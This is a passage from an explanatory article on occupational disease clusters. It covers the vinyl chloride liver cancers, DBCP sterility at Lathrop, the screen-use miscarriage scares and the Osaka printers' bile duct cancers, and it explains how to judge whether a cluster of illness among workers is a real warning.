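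The bone disease also led, by accident, to the first evidence of cancer. P. L. Viola, a doctor at a Belgian manufacturer's plant in Italy, tried to reproduce the bone disease in rats by exposing them to 30,000 ppm of vinyl chloride for four hours a day, five days a week. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, reports that 70% had developed tumours of the skin and lungs after ten months. Viola presented this result at a cancer congress in Houston in May 1970. The warning was serious but easy to discount, because the concentration was 60 times the workplace limit and the tumours were not in the liver.

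Cesare Maltoni, the director of a cancer institute in Bologna, then began a much larger series of experiments that eventually used more than 7,000 animals. He found angiosarcoma of the liver, the same tumour the Louisville workers had, in rats that had breathed 250 ppm, half the legal limit. Under a 1972 secrecy agreement, American and European manufacturers withheld these results from NIOSH, even when they met its officials in July 1973. Maltoni had presented early findings at a conference in Bologna that April, but they seem to have attracted little attention outside the industry.

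This delay affected how CDC first interpreted the evidence. Its report of 9 February 1974 still described the concentrations in the Italian animal experiments as far above anything likely in industry. Six days later, Maltoni presented his results at a public hearing in Washington. By October, Falk and colleagues were writing that the levels that caused the tumour in rats were "not uncommon" in workplaces.

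So the rat experiments had pointed to the danger before anyone recognised it in the workers. Soffritti and colleagues think that Maltoni's findings influenced Goodrich's decision to report the deaths. That is plausible, because the company was a party to the secrecy agreement and would have known what the same tumour in several of its workers implied. The two kinds of evidence were also much stronger together, because the deaths showed that the danger extended to humans and the experiments made it hard to blame another chemical in the plant.

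### From 500 parts per million to 1

In April 1974 OSHA issued an emergency limit of 50 ppm. By then an animal study funded by the chemical industry had found angiosarcoma in mice at that concentration, and in May Maltoni reported cancers in rats at 50 ppm too. On 1 October OSHA announced a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day, with short peaks of up to 5 ppm allowed. The workers' deaths had prompted OSHA to act, but it relied on the animal studies to choose the limit because nobody knew how much vinyl chloride the men had breathed in the 1940s and 1950s.

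Manufacturers said they could not meet the new limit, and their trade association challenged it in court. An industry-sponsored study estimated the cost at more than $25 billion, and Soffritti and colleagues cite a forecast of up to $90 billion and two million lost jobs. The appeals court upheld the standard in January 1975. It accepted that the facts were "on the frontiers of scientific knowledge" and, as Environmental Law Reporter noted, spent little time on whether the industry could comply. The limit took effect on 1 April.

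The industry complied quite easily. Within the year, one manufacturer announced a closed process that kept almost all of the gas away from workers, and it later licensed the process to competitors at a good profit. Some factories in the West closed because they could not meet the new rules. Even so, an analysis in 2000 put the total cost of compliance at $278 million, which meant the forecasts had been too high by a factor of between 90 and 320. Regulators would have been wrong to treat the forecasts as the cost of protecting workers, because they came from companies with a strong interest in a weaker limit and were made before the closed process was on the market.

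### Hairspray

Vinyl chloride was also a propellant in aerosol cans, including hairsprays and pesticides, so the public had been breathing it at home. In 1974 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that spraying such products in a small room could produce concentrations far above the workplace limit. The FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked manufacturers to withdraw them, and the EPA also suspended the use of vinyl chloride in pesticide sprays that year. Soffritti and colleagues date a ban on it in consumer aerosols to 1978.

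The warning came too late for some beauty salon workers. Pittsburgh Union Progress describes a woman who began using hairsprays containing vinyl chloride in 1966 and died of angiosarcoma of the liver in 2004. Researchers estimated her peak exposures at 129 to 1,234 ppm, comparable to those measured near a reactor cleaner's hands. Nobody knows how many other cases there were. A hairdresser with liver cancer had no plant physician to notice that a colleague had the same disease, and few doctors would have asked about hairspray used forty years earlier.

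### What kind of success was it?

In his 1997 note, Landrigan called the Louisville cases a "splendid" example of a SHE(O) and wrote that new cases among polymerisation workers had been virtually eliminated. That is true of people who started work after the limits changed, but deaths among those who had started earlier took much longer to stop. An international register sponsored by European plastics manufacturers had recorded 173 deaths by October 1993. Deaths peaked at about nine a year in the late 1970s and were still at about five a year in the early 1990s. StatPearls gives a total of 197 cases from 1974 to 2000.

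Whether vinyl chloride also causes other cancers is less clear. The early American studies found more brain and lung cancers than expected. A later European study of 14,351 workers found almost exactly the expected number of both, but nearly three times the expected number of liver cancers. Falk and Steenland conclude that the risk is probably limited to angiosarcoma. Soffritti and colleagues are less sure, particularly about brain cancer, and cite an allegation that one industry-funded study left out as many as two dozen brain cancer deaths. The larger studies support Falk and Steenland's conclusion, though they cannot exclude a small effect. The Louisville cluster was convincing because the tumour was so rare, so it could not have shown whether vinyl chloride also causes more common cancers.

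The response to Goodrich's report is hard to fault, since a legal limit 500 times stricter followed in little more than fourteen months. But the cancers were a poor early warning. American production had begun by about 1940, and the first known death among American polymerisation workers came in 1961. Latency explains that gap, but over the next thirteen years men at several plants died of an extraordinarily rare cancer before anyone connected the cases. Nor does latency excuse the failure to act on Dow's recommendation of 50 ppm, which toxicologists had made without relying on cancer cases in workers.

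The warning still mattered a great deal because the industry was young and growing fast. World production of vinyl chloride rose from about 7 million tonnes in 1971 to about 34 million in 2010. Without the new limits, many more people would have worked in the conditions that killed the Louisville men. But Soffritti and colleagues think high exposures probably continue in poorer countries, where some plants still use older technology.

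The new limit could do little for workers who had already cleaned reactors. Louisville Public Media's *Patients, Widows, Researchers Still Dealing With Toxic Legacy of Rubbertown Chemical* (2013) reports that at least 26 former Goodrich workers died of the cancer. One of them, Revis Crecelius, had cleaned vats only in the first year of a 39-year career. His doctors found the tumour in 1995, a year to the day after he retired, and he died five weeks later.

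## How did workers find that a pesticide had made them sterile?

Company doctors discovered the vinyl chloride cancers by comparing the histories of men who had died. Three years later, at a chemical plant in Lathrop, California, there were no such histories to compare, and the workers found the hazard themselves. Several men in one department noticed that hardly anyone there was having children.

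The plant belonged to Occidental Chemical. Its agricultural chemical division mixed, diluted and repackaged pesticides, and since 1962 these had included 1,2-dibromo-3-chloropropane (DBCP). Farmers put DBCP into the soil to kill nematodes, tiny worms that attack crop roots.

### Seven samples

The men had been talking about it for years. Michael Trout worked on the packaging line, and his widow told Trost (1981), in *Good Neighbor Policy*, that long before 1977 he had mentioned the talk at work that "no one was having babies". Bingham and Monforton, in *The pesticide DBCP and male infertility*, quote a union official's account of a lunch hour when several men admitted to each other that they were worried. One had a child but had been trying for a second for almost two years. Doctors had already examined the men's wives, so the men began to suspect that the problem was theirs. (Eula Bingham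 was the head of OSHA at the time.)

In late June and early July 1977 the local branch of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers Union asked seven men to provide semen samples, and one of the workers collected them. The laboratory would release results only to a doctor, so the union had them sent to Donald Whorton, a Berkeley physician who had advised it before. All seven samples were abnormal, although one of the men turned out to have had a vasectomy. The union and the company then both hired Whorton, who retested five of the men on 22 July. According to NIOSH's *Health Hazard Evaluation Determination Report* (1978), most of the five had no sperm and the rest had very few. On 21 July the union had asked NIOSH to investigate, and the company made the same request that month.

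Nobody had been monitoring these men's health for effects of DBCP. In 1961 toxicologists had published a paper advising "close observation of the health of people exposed", but Bingham and Monforton found that neither factory workers nor sprayers received any medical surveillance. Doctors examined workers at one DBCP plant that year but didn't check their testicular function. Shell, another manufacturer, later reviewed illness records at its two DBCP plants from 1973 onwards and found no testicular disease or low sperm counts, though the records could show low counts only if somebody had measured them.

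An ordinary company medical exam would have missed the problem too. The Lathrop men had normal sex drives, normal testosterone and no physical signs of damage, and earlier illnesses explained any abnormal results in their routine blood and urine tests. A man can be infertile for years without knowing it. Infertility also does not appear on death certificates or in hospital discharge records, so a registry search designed to find sentinel health events would not have found this hazard.

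The men did have the advantage of being a small, sociable group. When Whorton looked at how workers had joined the division, the only selection he could find was that one long-time employee had recruited men for his baseball team.

### The first 39 employees

Whorton, Krauss and colleagues (1977), in *Infertility in Male Pesticide Workers*, examined all 39 people who worked in the division. Thirty-six were men, and 11 of these had had vasectomies. Of the other 25, 14 had abnormal sperm counts. The results followed the length of time each man had worked there:

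| | Very low count | Intermediate | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| Sperm count (millions per millilitre) | 0 to 1 | 10 to 30 | 40 or more |
| Time in the division | At least 3 years | 1 to 3 years | At most 3 months |
| Mean time | 8 years | Not given | 0.08 years (about a month) |

Nine of the 11 men with very low counts had no sperm at all.

The groups do not overlap. If time in the division were unrelated to sperm count, the chance that the 11 men with the lowest counts among these 22 would also be the 11 longest-serving would be about 1 in 700,000. The men with low counts were six years older on average, but a six-year difference at around age 30 does not destroy sperm production, and age was unrelated to sperm count in the larger study that followed.

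Blood tests showed that the damage was in the testicles. The pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, releases follicle-stimulating hormone (FSH), which drives sperm production. Healthy sperm-producing tissue releases a substance that holds FSH down, so FSH rises when that tissue is damaged. If the pituitary had been the cause, FSH would have been low. Instead, it averaged 11.3 units in the men with very low sperm counts and 2.6 in the others. Nine men volunteered for biopsies, which showed that the worst affected had lost spermatogonia, the cells from which sperm develop.

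Whorton and colleagues wrote that they had not proved the cause "beyond doubt". Production workers switched between tasks, so nobody could tell how much of any one chemical a man had handled. The only available measure of exposure was time in the division, which did not separate one chemical from the others in the building.

### The rest of the plant

NIOSH then hired Whorton to examine the rest of the workforce. Of about 310 employees, 196 men took part, and 142 of them gave semen samples. Whorton's team classed 107 of these men as having been exposed to DBCP at some time and 35 as never exposed. Fourteen of the exposed men (13%) had no sperm, compared with one of the 35 unexposed men. Another 18 exposed men had sperm counts between 1 and 19 million, a range that included none of the unexposed men.

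For 91 of the exposed men, the team could estimate how long the exposure had lasted. Setting these estimates against sperm counts shows a steady increase in the share of men below 40 million:

| Months of exposure to DBCP | Men | Below 40 million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| 1 to 6 | 48 | 11 | 23% |
| 6 to 24 | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| 24 to 42 | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| 43 or more | 17 | 14 | 82% |

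These figures are rough. The team relied mostly on the men's memories because plant records from before 1976 were poor. Forty million is also a cautious threshold. Specialists disagreed about what counts as normal, and many men below that level can father children. But errors of memory would tend to weaken a pattern like this one, and the finding that some men had no sperm at all does not depend on the threshold.

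The team had hoped to replace semen samples with a blood test for FSH, which more workers would accept. But the test identified only half of the 32 men with sperm counts below 20 million, because FSH rises clearly only when sperm production has almost stopped. To catch this harm early, investigators would have had to ask healthy men for semen samples, and 112 employees did not take part even during the scandal, when both the union and the company were urging them to.

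### Which of a hundred chemicals?

The division used about 100 chemicals to make some 200 products, so the investigators needed a reason to blame DBCP in particular.

One reason was the quantity of DBCP. *NIOSH Conference on Dibromochloropropane* (Curry and Lybarger, 1979) includes the plant's production figures, which Whorton presented at a meeting in October 1977. In 1976 the division handled about 2.3 million pounds of DBCP. Ethylene dibromide and epichlorohydrin were also under suspicion because of their effects on animals or their similarity to known hazards, but the division handled only about 132,000 pounds of the first and 24,000 pounds of the second. Ethylene dibromide arrived by tank car three or four times a year, and three workers repackaged each delivery in a day and a half.

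DBCP was also known to damage the testicles of animals. In the 1950s Dow Chemical and a University of California laboratory working for Shell each exposed animals to its vapour, and in 1961 they published their results together. Male rats breathed it for seven hours a day, five days a week, for ten weeks. At 5 ppm their testicles weighed 19% less than those of unexposed rats, a difference that could have been due to chance. At 10 ppm they weighed 49% less. Rabbits and guinea pigs suffered similar damage at 12 ppm. Bingham and Monforton quote an internal Shell memorandum from 1958 that describes Dow as "very upset" by the effects on the testicles.

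The plant-wide study included men who had been exposed to DBCP without ever working in the division. For two or three years in the early 1960s, another department had soaked fertiliser pellets in it, and some of the men from that department were severely affected. So were some of the company's applicators, who spread the pesticide on farmers' fields. These cases were evidence that DBCP, rather than another chemical in the division, was the cause.

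Even so, NIOSH concluded that no one could have identified DBCP as the only cause from Occidental's own production records. Evidence from other plants with different mixtures of chemicals settled the matter. After Whorton telephoned Dow on 18 July, Dow arranged sperm counts at its DBCP factory in Magnolia, Arkansas, and found that 14 of the 18 men who made or packed DBCP had no sperm, compared with one of 25 office staff. These men had also worked with ethylene dibromide, so the Magnolia results alone would have left some doubt. At a DBCP plant in Israel, 12 of 23 workers also had no sperm.

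Shell's first tests in Denver found very low sperm counts in 39 exposed men, but counts were almost as low in 28 unexposed men. This suggested either that something else was harming everyone or that DBCP had no effect. Larry Lipshultz, a urologist advising Shell, went to Denver and found that the technician had been examining samples collected at the office before they had time to liquefy, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Most of the sperm were still trapped in the clotted part. Without an unexposed group, Shell might have attributed the low counts caused by this error to DBCP. After retesting, Lipshultz and his co-workers found counts below 20 million in 22% of the exposed men in Colorado and 10% of the unexposed, according to Hwang, Eisenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Gonadotoxic Effects of DBCP*.

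### Safe air, wet hands

The 1961 paper had recommended keeping DBCP below 1 ppm in workplace air. In early 1977 the eight-hour average at Lathrop was 0.4 ppm, so the air was safe by the standard of the time.

That standard rested on little evidence. The toxicologists had found some effects at 5 ppm, the lowest concentration they tested, and set their limit at a fifth of that, 1 ppm. Hwang and colleagues point out that rats convert DBCP into harmful products more readily than people do, which would suggest that the limit was cautious. But they also cite later experiments in which rabbits were about ten times as sensitive as rats to DBCP vapour. If people had been as sensitive as rabbits, the limit would have left them no safety margin.

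The men may also have absorbed a good deal of DBCP through their skin, which air samplers could not measure. The 1961 paper warned that DBCP passes through skin and that standard rubber or neoprene gloves did not keep it out. Farnham Soto, a union representative at Lathrop, told Trost that the men handled DBCP "like you would water" and flicked puddles of it around with their fingers. Jeffrey Chapman, who worked at Shell's Denver plant, told the NIOSH conference that he used to unblock a reactor by opening the bottom and letting DBCP pour over the floor while he stood in it with his wrenches.

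Nobody measured how much of the pesticide the men absorbed through their skin, and the air may have contained more of it in earlier years. So the Lathrop study cannot show that 0.4 ppm in the air is enough to make a man sterile, only that keeping the air below 1 ppm was not enough to protect workers who also got the liquid on their skin.

The men took precautions against the dangers they knew about. They wore rubber gloves and protective gear when they packaged organophosphate insecticides, which they called "the poisons" and which can make a person vomit within minutes. DBCP caused no illness that they could feel. The label's only instructions were to avoid breathing the vapour and to work in a well-ventilated area, and it did not mention testicles. Shell had persuaded the US Department of Agriculture that people would smell DBCP at 1.7 ppm and so have adequate warning, although 1.7 ppm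 is above the recommended limit. Chapman said he would have worn more protection if anyone had told him about the risk of sterility.

Bobby Craft of NIOSH opened the conference by saying there had been enough information to prevent the problem, and asked, "Why did we let it happen?" It happened partly because the information stayed in journals and company files. The manager of Shell's Denver plant said he had not known about the animal results until July 1977.

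### Who recovered?

Sperm take about 72 days to develop and another two or three weeks to mature, so damage to the testicles shows in a sperm count within months. Recovery can, in principle, show as quickly if enough spermatogonia survive to restart production. Whorton suspected that the damage could reach "a point of no return".

Follow-up studies suggest that he was right. In a 1980 study summarised by Hwang and colleagues, Whorton and a co-author re-examined 21 men after a year. Six of the nine with low sperm counts had recovered, but none of the 12 with no sperm had. Trost reported in 1981 that 12 of the Lathrop men were still sterile after four years. Michael Trout was one of five who had regained their fertility. His second son was born 13 months before Trout died of a brain tumour, which his widow blamed on the pesticides. At the Israeli plant, three of nine men with no sperm had recovered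 after 17 years.

Men with shorter exposures did much better. *Determinants of spermatogenesis recovery among workers exposed to 1,2-dibromo-3-chloropropane*, a study from Dow, followed workers with at most 18 months of exposure for up to 11 years. Of 26 men who had stopped producing sperm, 19 started again, and 13 reached normal counts. The longer follow-up accounts for some of the difference from Lathrop, but probably not all of it.

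This is why the delay in finding the hazard mattered so much. Unlike a cancer that takes twenty years to appear, the damage from DBCP could have been detected early enough to help the first workers exposed. A few dozen sperm counts in the mid-1960s would probably have revealed the problem, and many of the men affected by then would have recovered.

No one knows whether DBCP also causes cancer in people. It causes cancer in rats and mice, and IARC classifies it as a possible human carcinogen.

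### Farm workers

The factory findings were a warning for the much larger group of people who applied DBCP to fields. The evidence about this group is harder to interpret.

Researchers in California found slightly lower sperm counts in applicators who had worked with DBCP for more than two months in the previous year, but no increase in infertility. A study of 76 DBCP workers from six states found median counts of 2.7 million in applicators and 17.8 million in farmers, compared with 73 million in salesmen and 101.5 million in researchers. But its reference group came from New York City, and the occupations differed in many other ways. Studies of pineapple workers in Hawaii contradicted each other. Doctors in Costa Rica reported lower counts in men with more exposure, but the doctors had started with 72 men who had come to a clinic because they could not have children.

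Hwang and colleagues conclude that nobody has clearly shown a lasting effect of DBCP in agricultural workers. They also accept a US judge's 2009 statement that only factory studies had linked DBCP to a complete absence of sperm. One of the coauthors, Lipshultz, was Shell's consultant in 1977. But *Parallel assessment of male reproductive function in workers and wild rats* treats it as established that DBCP left some banana plantation workers permanently infertile.

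Hwang and colleagues are right about how weak the agricultural studies are, but the judge's statement goes too far. Whorton tested 14 of Occidental's field staff, who were applicators, set-up men and truck drivers. Nine had sperm counts below 40 million and two had no sperm, one of them a tractor driver who specialised in DBCP.

Air measurements suggest why results varied. In a trial application in September 1977, Shell measured an average of 8 parts per billion (ppb) around the tractor driver and 34 ppb around his helper. The Lathrop factory's air contained 400 ppb (0.4 ppm), so a farmer who treated his fields once a year inhaled far less than a factory worker. But during the trial the helper overfilled a tank, and the concentration around him reached 1,340 ppb as he cleaned up the spill. Someone who applied DBCP every day, often spilled it and had no protective clothing could easily have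 had as much exposure as a factory worker. Some plantation workers were probably harmed in this way, although no study gives a reliable number.

### Who was protected, and when

American companies and regulators responded quickly. Dow and Shell stopped production on 12 August 1977, 25 days after Whorton's telephone call, and California banned production in the state. On 23 August the union petitioned OSHA for a limit of 1 ppb. OSHA issued an emergency limit of 10 ppb on 9 September, and on 17 March 1978 it published a permanent limit of 1 ppb, averaged over an eight-hour day. That was a thousandth of the level recommended in 1961. OSHA also prohibited skin and eye contact and required employers to provide regular medical examinations.

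No human study had shown that 1 ppb was safe or that 10 ppb was not. OSHA justified the lower figure by citing cancers in two animal species, damage to men's fertility, and industry's success in reaching 1 ppb with another dangerous chemical. Nobody challenged it effectively, although a peach growers' association suggested giving the work to volunteers who wanted no more children.

OSHA's emergency limit did not cover people who applied DBCP in the field, so farm workers had to rely on the EPA. In September 1977, the EPA announced that it intended to suspend the pesticide. It made the ban permanent in November 1979 for every crop except pineapples in Hawaii, and ended that exception in 1985.

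None of these measures protected workers in other countries. The Standard Fruit Company had been using DBCP on banana plantations in Costa Rica and Honduras since 1969, in containers with English labels that did not warn of sterility. When Dow told the company in 1977 that it was stopping shipments, Standard Fruit threatened to claim breach of contract. The two companies then agreed that Standard Fruit would cover Dow's liability for any injuries and follow OSHA's rules on protective clothing and training. Bingham and Monforton cite shipping records and invoices, released in later lawsuits, which show that Shell sold DBCP to growers in the Ivory Coast until 1980. Another American manufacturer, Amvac, sold it to companies in the Philippines, Honduras and Nicaragua in 1979. Plantations in Central America used it until 1985 by the earliest estimate, and some in the Philippines used it until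 about 1986.

Tens of thousands of plantation workers later sued. Some of the claims were false. In one group of cases in California, the court found that laboratory reports had been falsified and that plaintiffs who claimed to be sterile had fathered children. Other claims were settled without a trial of the medical evidence. A 1997 settlement covered 26,000 workers and paid them an average of about $1,500 each. By the time the workers sued, it was very difficult to tell which claims were genuine, because nobody had measured the men's exposure or tested their sperm while they were working with DBCP.

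## When is a cluster of illness among workers a real warning?

At Louisville and Lathrop, people correctly suspected that the work was harming workers. Other workers have noticed just as many sick colleagues and wrongly blamed their work, because some workplaces will always have more illness than others by chance. How seriously to take a cluster depends above all on how common the disease is.

### Four cases of a common disease

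Suppose the four Louisville men had developed a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 each year, instead of angiosarcoma. In 6.3 years the department's 270 workers contributed about 1,700 person-years, so the expected number of cases is 1.7. If cases occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of exactly *k* cases when the expected number is λ is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, a formula called the Poisson distribution. For λ = 1.7 it gives:

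| Cases | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 or more | 9% |

Four or more cases of this disease would occur by chance about 9% of the time. For four angiosarcomas, the chance was 1 in 17 million, even under the most cautious assumptions.

Among 1,000 plants like this one, none of them with any hazard, about 93 would have four or more cases, and about two would have seven or more. Workers at those two plants would see at least four times the expected number of cases and would probably ask for an investigation. Nobody would ask for one at the 180 or so plants with no cases.

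Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons, and they usually require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. To keep the chance of a false alarm anywhere among 1,000 plants below 5%, an investigator has to disregard any result that chance would produce more than once in 20,000 plants. A plant would then need ten cases to count as a warning, whereas five would be enough at a single plant chosen in advance. The Louisville cluster passes easily, since its probability of 1 in 17 million, multiplied by 1,000, is only 1 in 17,000. But the stricter test would miss most real hazards that cause common diseases. If something at one plant had tripled the rate, the expected number of cases there would be about five, and the plant would reach ten only 4% of the time.

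An investigator can also create a cluster by drawing its boundaries after seeing the cases. At a site with ten departments of 270 people, all at the same ordinary risk, the chance that at least one department has four or more cases is 62%. Someone who notices that department and calculates the chance for it alone will get 9%, because the calculation leaves out the other nine. Choosing the dates or diagnoses after seeing the cases can mislead in the same way, for example if the study period begins with the first case. Epidemiologists call this the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the tightest group of holes.

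The best protection against a false alarm is to test the suspicion on people who played no part in raising it. Companies did this for vinyl chloride by searching the records of other plants, and Dow did it for DBCP by arranging sperm counts in Arkansas. NIOSH did the same for computer screens and found that the suspicion was wrong.

### Miscarriages among screen users

According to *Investigation of Spontaneous Abortion Among Video Display Terminal Users* (Schnorr, Grajewski and colleagues, 1991), the scare over computer screens began in 1980 with a cluster of birth defects among women who used them at the Toronto Star newspaper. Reports of other clusters followed, mostly of miscarriages. The suggested explanations were long hours of sitting, stress, and the screens' electromagnetic fields.

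One of these clusters was in the accounting department of a company in Dallas, which had 29 screens. *Reproductive hazards in the workplace* (Landrigan, Melius and colleagues, 1983) describes how investigators sought interviews with all 69 women who worked there and tried to trace 23 who had recently left. Seven of the women's 22 pregnancies in three years had ended in miscarriage. Among the 19 pregnancies that the investigators compared with published rates for the mother's age and the week of pregnancy, there were six miscarriages, against an expected 1.5. At those rates, the probability of six or more was 0.0045, or about 1 in 220.

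One in every 220 departments like this would have such a cluster by chance, and so many offices were using screens by then that some were likely to have one. All seven women who miscarried had conceived within the same 14 months, when only five others conceived and carried to term, so the cluster would have looked much more alarming to anyone who considered only those months.

Nothing in the department suggested that the screens caused the miscarriages. Women who used them full time had about the same rate of miscarriage as the others. Women who sat within five feet of a screen had a slightly higher rate (3 of 7 pregnancies, compared with 4 of 13), but with so few pregnancies the difference could easily be due to chance. The following year four more women became pregnant, and all carried to term. This was only weak reassurance, because at the earlier miscarriage rate of about one in three,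 all four would have carried to term about one time in five.

Settling the question took a much larger group. About 15% of pregnancies end in miscarriage, and Landrigan and colleagues calculated that investigators would need about 320 pregnancies to detect a doubling of that rate. Finding that many would take more than 3,000 workers, because only some women are married, fertile and not using birth control.

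### The telephone operators

NIOSH found a suitable group at two telephone companies in eight southeastern states. Directory assistance operators looked up numbers on screens all day. General operators, who answered when a caller dialled 0, used small LED or neon-tube displays. The jobs were otherwise very similar. Both groups sat for about seven hours a day and took calls less than a second apart, while computers and supervisors constantly monitored them.

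Schnorr and colleagues used company records to identify 5,544 women aged 18 to 33 in the right jobs. They reached 4,475, of whom 95% agreed to take part. They then interviewed the 2,430 who had been married during the study period, 1983 to 1986. Of these, 730 had a total of 882 eligible pregnancies. The women and the interviewers believed it was a general study of pregnancy among office workers, so their opinions about screens were less likely to affect the answers.

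Payroll records showed how many hours each woman had worked with a screen during her pregnancy. They were much better evidence than the job titles or women's memories that most earlier studies had relied on. About 52% of the general operators who had not used a screen while pregnant said they had, probably because they counted their own displays as screens.

The miscarriage rate was 14.8% among screen users and 15.9% among the other operators. After adjustment for smoking and other known risks, screen users' odds of miscarriage were 0.93 times those of the other operators (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.38). The rate was no higher with longer use. It was 15.6% for women who did not use a screen in the first three months of pregnancy, 17.2% for those who used one for up to 25 hours a week, and 15.4% for those who used one for longer.

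Poor methods are less likely to explain the study's negative result because it did find higher miscarriage rates in women who smoked heavily, had more than eight alcoholic drinks a month, had a thyroid disorder or had miscarried before. Schnorr and colleagues also checked some of the reported miscarriages against the birth certificates of later children, and found that the two groups had reported them about equally well.

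They also measured the fields and found that the screens produced very low frequency fields, which the other displays did not. Extremely low frequency fields, the kind that household wiring gives off, were similar at the abdomens of operators in both groups and no stronger than in an ordinary home. X-rays were at background level.

The study could not rule out an increase of up to 38% in the odds of miscarriage. It also could not test whether stress causes miscarriages, because NIOSH had deliberately chosen two equally stressful jobs. It covered only two screen models. *NIOSH says VDTs not a threat to pregnant women* (1998) reports that the second part of the study also found no effect on birth weight or premature birth.

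Other researchers mostly agreed. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Reproductive Effects* (2011) reviews ten studies of miscarriage and counts two that found a significant increase. (Its table suggests a third, which found a small increase in current pregnancies but none in earlier ones.) None of eight studies of birth defects found an excess. One exception, a 1992 study by Lindbohm and colleagues, found almost no increase in miscarriage among screen users as a whole but 3.4 times the risk in women whose screens had strong magnetic fields. A few badly designed models may have done some harm, but screens in general did not cause the clusters.

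### Bile duct cancer in Osaka

The Osaka printers worked for Sanyo-CYP. After the first two cases of bile duct cancer, in 1996 and 1997, people at the company suspected the solvents, but the company took no effective action. In March 2011 friends of the victims went to a small private organisation, the Kansai Occupational Safety and Health Center. Kawamoto, who worked at a similar centre near Tokyo, writes that every occupational cancer in Japan has come to light because the victims themselves spoke up.

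The centre asked Shinji Kumagai, an occupational health researcher, to investigate, and in May 2012 he reported five patients, four of whom had died. Kumagai, Kurumatani and colleagues soon published the first full study, *Cholangiocarcinoma among offset colour proof-printing workers*. It describes a basement room with seven printing machines and very little ventilation. The men wiped ink off a rubber roller with solvent each time they changed colours, 300 to 800 times over two shifts. In the 1990s they used about 45 litres of solvent a day. They wore plastic gloves but no respirators.

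Kumagai and colleagues used old employee lists and the memories of former coworkers to identify 62 men who had worked in the section for at least a year between 1991 and 2006. Eleven had developed the cancer, and six of these had died by the end of 2011. The expected number of deaths at national rates was 0.00204, so the men had died of the cancer at about 2,900 times the normal rate.

The chance of six or more deaths is about 1 in 10 quintillion (a 1 followed by 19 zeros), which is too small for multiple comparisons to explain. *Estimating the probability of multiple incidences of the same cancer type* (Watanabe, Fukai and Tatemichi, 2024) puts the number of workplaces in Japan at 5.91 million. Even if someone had searched each of them for a hundred different diseases, the chance of finding one result like this would be about 1 in 17 billion.

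Such a number rules out chance but does not identify the cause. None of the eleven patients drank heavily or tested positive for hepatitis B or C. The inks were ordinary, and the company used less of them than most printers, which left the solvents as a possible cause. When the news broke, IARC had classified dichloromethane as a possible human carcinogen and 1,2-dichloropropane as "not classifiable", because there was too little evidence to judge the latter.

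The company had stopped using dichloromethane in 1996, which helped investigators separate the effects of the two solvents. Six of the 17 patients known by the end of 2012 had worked only with 1,2-dichloropropane. Men exposed to it alone had about 1,000 times the normal risk, not much less than men who had worked with both solvents. The risk also rose steeply with dose. Kubo and colleagues report that it was more than 10,000 times normal above 1,000 ppm-years of exposure, and that all 17 patients had at least 600. Tumours from four patients had about 30 times as many DNA mutations as ordinary bile duct cancers, and bacteria treated with 1,2-dichloropropane developed part of the tumours' mutation pattern.

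In March 2013 the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2013) concluded that long exposure to high concentrations of 1,2-dichloropropane had very probably caused the cancers. It had already told employers in July 2012 to reduce exposure to chlorinated cleaning solvents as a precaution.

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare had also looked for cases elsewhere. It inspected 561 printing plants and surveyed 18,000 by post, according to its *印刷事業場における胆管がんに係る対応について* (2013). By mid-June 2013 its experts had reviewed 21 claims from printing workers and accepted 20. Of those 20, 17 came from the Osaka company, two from a plant in Miyagi and one from a plant in Aichi. By 2017 the total for Japan was 38.

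The exact cause remains somewhat uncertain because the solvents contained impurities that nobody can now identify, but 1,2-dichloropropane was almost certainly the main one. Cases have continued to appear. *Occupational cholangiocarcinoma diagnosed 18 years after the end of exposure to 1,2-dichloropropane* (Kinoshita, Sato and colleagues, 2019) describes one, and *Immune Microenvironmental Analysis of Intraductal Papillary Neoplasms of the Bile Duct* (Kinoshita, Kubo and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of patients from the company at 22.

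### What separated the two clusters

| | Dallas office | Osaka printers |
|---|---|---|
| How common is the illness? | About 15% of pregnancies | Extremely rare before age 50 |
| Observed and expected | 6 miscarriages, 1.5 expected | 6 deaths, 0.002 expected |
| Probability by chance | 1 in 220 | 1 in 10 quintillion |
| Did risk rise with exposure? | No | Yes, steeply |
| Did other exposed groups have an excess? | No, in the NIOSH study | Yes, at other printing plants |
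| What happened next? | Four pregnancies, all to term | More cancers |

The number of cases is the same in both columns, so it is a poor guide to whether a cluster is real. In Osaka, the rarity of the disease showed that something was wrong, and the pattern of exposure and the cases at other plants then showed the cause.

A cluster can be real even if the condition is not especially rare. Low sperm counts are fairly common, but at Lathrop they closely followed how long the men had worked in the division. Sometimes the evidence is less clear. In 1981 NIOSH investigated reports of impotence at an Alabama plant that made diaminostilbene, a chemical used to make fabrics look brighter. Landrigan and colleagues report that 14 of 39 men described present or past difficulties. That figure is hard to judge because impotence is common and nobody had yet interviewed men in other departments. But 8 of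 28 men also had low testosterone, and the chemical's structure resembles that of a synthetic female hormone. The number of cases proved little, but these clues made further study well worthwhile.

### How often do investigators find a cause?

Published discoveries make clusters look more reliable as warnings than they are, because a cluster with a clear cause is much more likely to reach a journal. Watanabe and colleagues found only four studies that compared cancer in an exposed group of fewer than 300 workers with the general population. Three of the four, including the one in Osaka, found a clear excess of cancer.

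Investigators have found causes much less often for clusters that workers or doctors reported before anyone knew how they would turn out. Besides the Dallas office, US investigators looked into pregnancy clusters among screen users at telephone companies in Michigan and Atlanta and at an airline in San Francisco. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, evaluations attributed such clusters to chance. Landrigan and colleagues describe three NIOSH investigations of reproductive harm, of which one (DBCP) had found a cause, one (Dallas) had not, and one (diaminostilbene) was unfinished. These examples are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that an investigation of a common illness will usually end without finding a cause. Failing to find a cause doesn't prove that there was none. With only 22 pregnancies to study, the Dallas investigators could have missed a considerable hazard.

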